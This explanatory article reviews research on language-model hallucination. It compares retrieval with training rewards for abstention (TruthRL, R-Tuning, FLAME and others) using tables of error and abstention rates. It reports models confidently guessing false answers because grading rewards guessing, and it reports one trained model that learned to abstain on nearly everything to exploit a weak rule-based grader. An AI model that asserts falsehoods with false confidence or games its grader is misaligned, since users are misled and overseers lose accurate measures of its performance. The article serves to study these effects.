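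The experiment also does not show how much the benchmarks contributed to that habit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks would encourage guessing through developers, who choose training data and methods partly by the scores their models get. That is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures how much less a model would guess if its developers had used different benchmarks.

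### Does search remove the incentive?

Kalai and colleagues cite Shuster and colleagues' study among the evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination. But they say their argument about grading applies to any language model, including one that can search. When a search fails to produce a confident answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search also may not help with errors that don't come from missing facts, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

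Proponents of grounding reply that good search leaves far fewer questions on which the model has to guess. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly from memory and guesses on the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time. It makes about 36 false statements. Now add a retriever that finds the answer to 78% of those 40 questions, about the rate DPR achieved on Google queries, and assume that the chatbot reads the passages correctly. It then has to guess on only about 9 questions and makes about 8 false statements. Retrieval has removed more than three quarters of the errors without changing the incentive to guess.

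Training the same chatbot to abstain perfectly, without retrieval, would remove all 36 errors but leave 40 questions unanswered. Adding retrieval to that training would let it answer 91 questions correctly and abstain on 9. Real systems do worse because they sometimes misread passages or search for answers that no document contains.

ChatGPT could not search at launch, so it could not ground its answers in retrieved documents. The current version can use tools to find newer information, but OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* still warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in incorrect answers.

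### Objections to the theory

The argument that models guess because they are rewarded for guessing does not require a model to deliberate. It requires only that developers' choices change how probable a reply such as "I don't know" is. Training can make such replies more or less probable, and GPT-5-mini abstains much more often than o4-mini, although both are language models. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument, on the grounds that a language model only generates text and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, what OpenAI calls guessing is the only thing a model can do. This is a fair warning against picturing the model as a student weighing up an exam question, but "I don't know" is also text that a model can generate.

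Another difficulty is that the 2025 theory defines hallucination differently from the earlier work it extends, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which had no prompts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper counts falsehoods instead. Its bound covers both definitions because it assumes that the training text contains no errors, so any false statement must be absent from it. But when a chatbot correctly infers something new, only the earlier definition counts the statement as a hallucination.

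*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the most relevant criticism for choosing between the grounding and training hypotheses. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but analyse the training objective without separating the two in an experiment. The 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but what counts as an honest reply differs.

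## What happens when retrieval and training are changed separately?

To separate the effects of missing information from those of the reward for answering, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close by training small chatbots with rewards that differed in how they treated abstention, and testing them with and without retrieved documents.

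The researchers mainly used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, both already post-trained. They trained the models further on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts; and MuSiQue, which chains two to four simple questions into one. For those three, a retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A larger model compared each answer with a reference answer, so a hallucination here means a factually wrong answer. In both settings, the prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

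### A separate reward for abstention

TruthRL gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of one point, so abstaining is better when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained models with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

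The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question. It makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The table shows how far an abstention's reward is above or below the average when it is the only abstention among four answers.

| The other three answers | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL reward |
|---|---|---|
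| Three false | 0 | +0.75 |
| One right, two false | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Three right | −1.50 | −0.75 |

TruthRL encourages abstention when false answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. The right-or-wrong reward never encourages abstention, and in training it quickly drove abstention to nearly zero.

### Retrieval and TruthRL, separately and together

The averages over the four test sets for Llama are below. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

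| Llama 3.1 8B | False answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, no retrieval | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Prompted only, with retrieval | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| TruthRL, no retrieval | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| TruthRL, with retrieval | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

On average, retrieval alone gave Llama more right answers but no fewer false ones, because the model also abstained less. False answers fell from 53.9% to 49.0% on HotpotQA but rose from 64.7% to 73.0% on MuSiQue, where one retrieved passage is seldom enough to answer the question.

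TruthRL alone cut false answers by 32.6 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Adding retrieval to TruthRL then raised right answers by 13.4 points and lowered false ones by 1.7. In this experiment, training accounted for most of the drop in false answers, and the gain in right answers came from retrieval. Wei and colleagues do not state whether they tested one trained model in both settings or trained a separate one for each, so the last two rows may differ in the model as well as the documents.

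Llama's result did not hold for Qwen. With prompting alone, retrieval cut Qwen's false answers from 61.4% to 46.5% and raised its right answers from 22.7% to 38.6%, while abstention hardly changed. After TruthRL training, retrieval roughly doubled Qwen's right answers, from 18.6% to 37.6%, and cut abstention from 68.5% to 47.8%, but it did not reduce false answers, which went from 12.9% to 14.6%.

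### Comparing rewards

Training on CRAG could improve a model in ways unrelated to abstention, so the prompted model is an imperfect baseline for TruthRL. The right-or-wrong version is a better baseline because it used the same algorithm. The next table gives false answers first and right answers second.

| Training | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, with retrieval | Qwen, no retrieval | Qwen, with retrieval |
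|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% / 24.8% | 58.9% / 41.1% | 78.7% / 21.3% | 59.1% / 40.9% |
| RLHF | 57.8% / 20.7% | 49.6% / 42.9% | 62.5% / 21.8% | 45.6% / 41.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% / 36.7% | 47.7% / 52.2% | 70.6% / 28.6% | 50.1% / 47.9% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% / 31.0% | 18.8% / 44.4% | 12.9% / 18.6% | 14.6% / 37.6% |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, retrieval reduced Llama's false answers by 15.6 points. Right answers rose by almost the same amount, because a model that always answers can only give fewer false answers by giving more right ones. With documents available, changing the reward reduced false answers by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8. Without documents, the same change reduced false answers by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7.

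The reward therefore had a larger effect on false answers than retrieval did, but only retrieval increased correct answers. The sizes of these effects are specific to this retriever and these questions. Even with documents, the most accurate version of Llama answered only about half the questions correctly, so a better retriever could have improved accuracy considerably.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers eliminated abstention and, without retrieval, raised Llama's false answers from 53.1% to 75.2%. The argument about imitating a better-informed writer predicts this. The training also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%, perhaps because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. With TruthRL, GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, to 84.6%.

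RLHF had mixed effects. Without retrieval, Llama gave more false answers and far fewer correct ones after RLHF than with prompting alone, while Qwen hardly changed. With retrieval, both models improved a little. Both had already been through post-training, so these figures do not measure the effect of RLHF on a model fresh from initial training.

### Abstaining on the right questions

TruthRL avoided false answers better than a model could by abstaining at random. On a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama got right, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% falsely. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning or the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them falsely. On questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, TruthRL cut false answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly by raising right answers from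 49.5% to 68.9%.

Teaching the model to abstain by imitation worked less well. In a method called R-Tuning, the researchers asked the model each training question 256 times, labelled the questions it never got right "I don't know", and fine-tuned it on the result. Without retrieval, Qwen's false answers fell to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. With retrieval, Llama abstained on only 11.1% of questions and answered 48.8% wrongly. On GSM8K, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of problems, most of which it could solve before the training.

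The reward also needs a grader that can identify right answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule-based check during training, Llama learned to abstain on almost everything. On CRAG, it gave false answers to 3.6% of questions and right answers to none.

### How much should an abstention earn?

If a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and earns *r* for abstaining, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *r* on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, using IBM's Granite with 2 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 billion. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

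| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Granite 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The questions had four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. At *r* = −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite got a little under half the questions right before this training. If it could barely tell easy questions from hard ones, its best policy would switch from answering nearly everything to answering nothing once the threshold passed its average accuracy, which is roughly what happened. Qwen changed more gradually. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences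 in the table mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained, and reinforcement learning alone did not change that because, as Goldberg had warned, the algorithm had no abstentions to reward. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems. Compared with the original model, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

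Wei and colleagues tested three values of the reward on CRAG, with retrieval. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced Llama's false answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also reduced its right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering it to −0.5 increased right answers by only about one percentage point and false answers by 7.5 points. The best value depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer, which differs between a quiz and a medical service.

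### Larger models and longer answers

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than current commercial ones, and TruthRL helped larger models less. On CRAG with retrieval, it reduced false answers by 24.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 8.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave fewer false answers to begin with. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rate of false answers across the four datasets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was prompted but not trained with TruthRL, was right more often, at 65.1%, but it was still wrong 28.3% of the time and abstained on only the remaining 6.6% of questions.

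The questions also have short answers that a grader can mark as right, wrong or abstained. A biography or a piece of medical advice may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single score of +1 or −1 would give a model little guidance about which sentences to leave out.

### When the documents lack the answer

Retrieval can make a model less likely to abstain, as it did with prompted Llama. This matters most when the documents do not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible answer to the question from them. The answer does not have to be true, so a program can apply the test without being given the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels of sufficiency matched human labels for 93% of 115 difficult questions.

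In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model without documents has good reason to decline such questions, so developers would want much of this drop.

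The 115 questions with human labels show more directly what happens when the documents fall short.

| Model | Sufficient documents: right / abstained / false | Insufficient documents: right / abstained / false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |

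Claude's false answers were more than ten times as common when the documents were insufficient, while GPT-4o's were only slightly more common. Every model abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient documents, so missing information did not always lead to a false answer. But only 52 questions had insufficient documents, and they may have been harder in other ways too.

On larger question sets, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose these correct answers. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the documents supplied a fact it lacked, and sometimes it could guess because the question was yes-or-no. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to decide when to withhold an answer, based on whether the documents were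 labelled sufficient and on the chatbot's own estimate of its confidence. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10%.

The researchers also tried to train the chatbot itself to abstain. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on 2,000 questions with documents, and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know". In one version, they replaced only answers to questions whose documents were insufficient. With that version, abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% of questions before fine-tuning to 2.2%, and false answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The researchers had kept the saved copy of the model that gave the most right answers, which favours guessing.

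Rashtchian, who co-wrote the paper, later listed better reinforcement learning or fine-tuning for abstention as an open question. TruthRL is one answer for small models. Google has also worked on retrieval. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context and only then answers.

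### Imitating answers written with documents

Developers can also use retrieval to write more accurate training examples, but a model that learns from them may later have to answer without the retrieved documents. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) tested this with biographies written by Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained. The study used 500 people for training and 183 for testing, and software checked each fact in the resulting biographies against Wikipedia.

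Some versions learned to imitate example biographies. Others learned from pairs of biographies through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. All the trained versions wrote the test biographies without retrieval.

| Llama 2 7B | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
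| Untrained, no retrieval | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own more factual biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval reduced errors when the model had the documents while writing, but errors increased when the documents were used only to write the training examples. The difference between the two imitation versions is small. The DPO result is harder to dismiss, because the model produced about 14 more wrong facts per biography than the version that learned from its own text. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to produce facts it does not know. The same prediction follows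 from Gao's argument about imitation.

FLAME proposed a remedy in which a model learns to imitate its own answers to factual questions and human answers to everything else. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Preference training for helpfulness then raised the number of wrong facts per biography from 19.5 to 28.7. Adding a reward for factual accuracy barely changed that number (28.5) but slightly increased the number of correct facts.

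Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found no such benefit when they applied the first stage of FLAME to Qwen 3 4B. Software judged 34.0% of the claims in the model's biographies to be supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model's own answers include mistakes, and training on them can reinforce those mistakes.

Becker and colleagues had more success editing human answers. They tested the model on each claim and deleted those it could not recall consistently. To test whether unknown facts caused the problem, they built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to rewrite and the same 302 refusals, but different shares of known facts. They then had each trained model write 500 biographies.

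| Training facts the model already knew | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained entirely on known facts refused often. This experiment is better evidence for the imitation argument than Gekhman and colleagues' because it measures how often models refuse, not just the loss of old knowledge. However, it covers only one base model and one dataset, and the known-facts answers each contained more claims. The model that refused often also gave fewer correct facts overall.

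Later stages of post-training can restore some caution, so post-training as a whole does not always push a model towards guessing. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training, and 229 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8% over the same stages.

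### Guessing in current models

Current commercial models also differ widely in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test of factual recall that models take without documents or search tools. It gives a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and scores abstention as zero, as TruthRL's reward does. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm behind it, also reports a "hallucination rate":

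hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The rate therefore excludes the questions a model got right. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Search did not cause the gap, because none of the models could use it. But the companies' models differ in training data, rewards and much else, and the test cannot show which of these differences did.

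A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% were wrong. Claude has the higher accuracy but Carbon has the higher net score, so which model looks better depends on the measure a developer chooses.

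A model can guess less without becoming less accurate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not show that guessing increased, because it comes from a later version of the test, released in October, which removed questions that had become too easy.

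Google's FACTS benchmarks score recall, search and the use of supplied text separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help.

Search still depends on the model's existing knowledge. The launch post for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.
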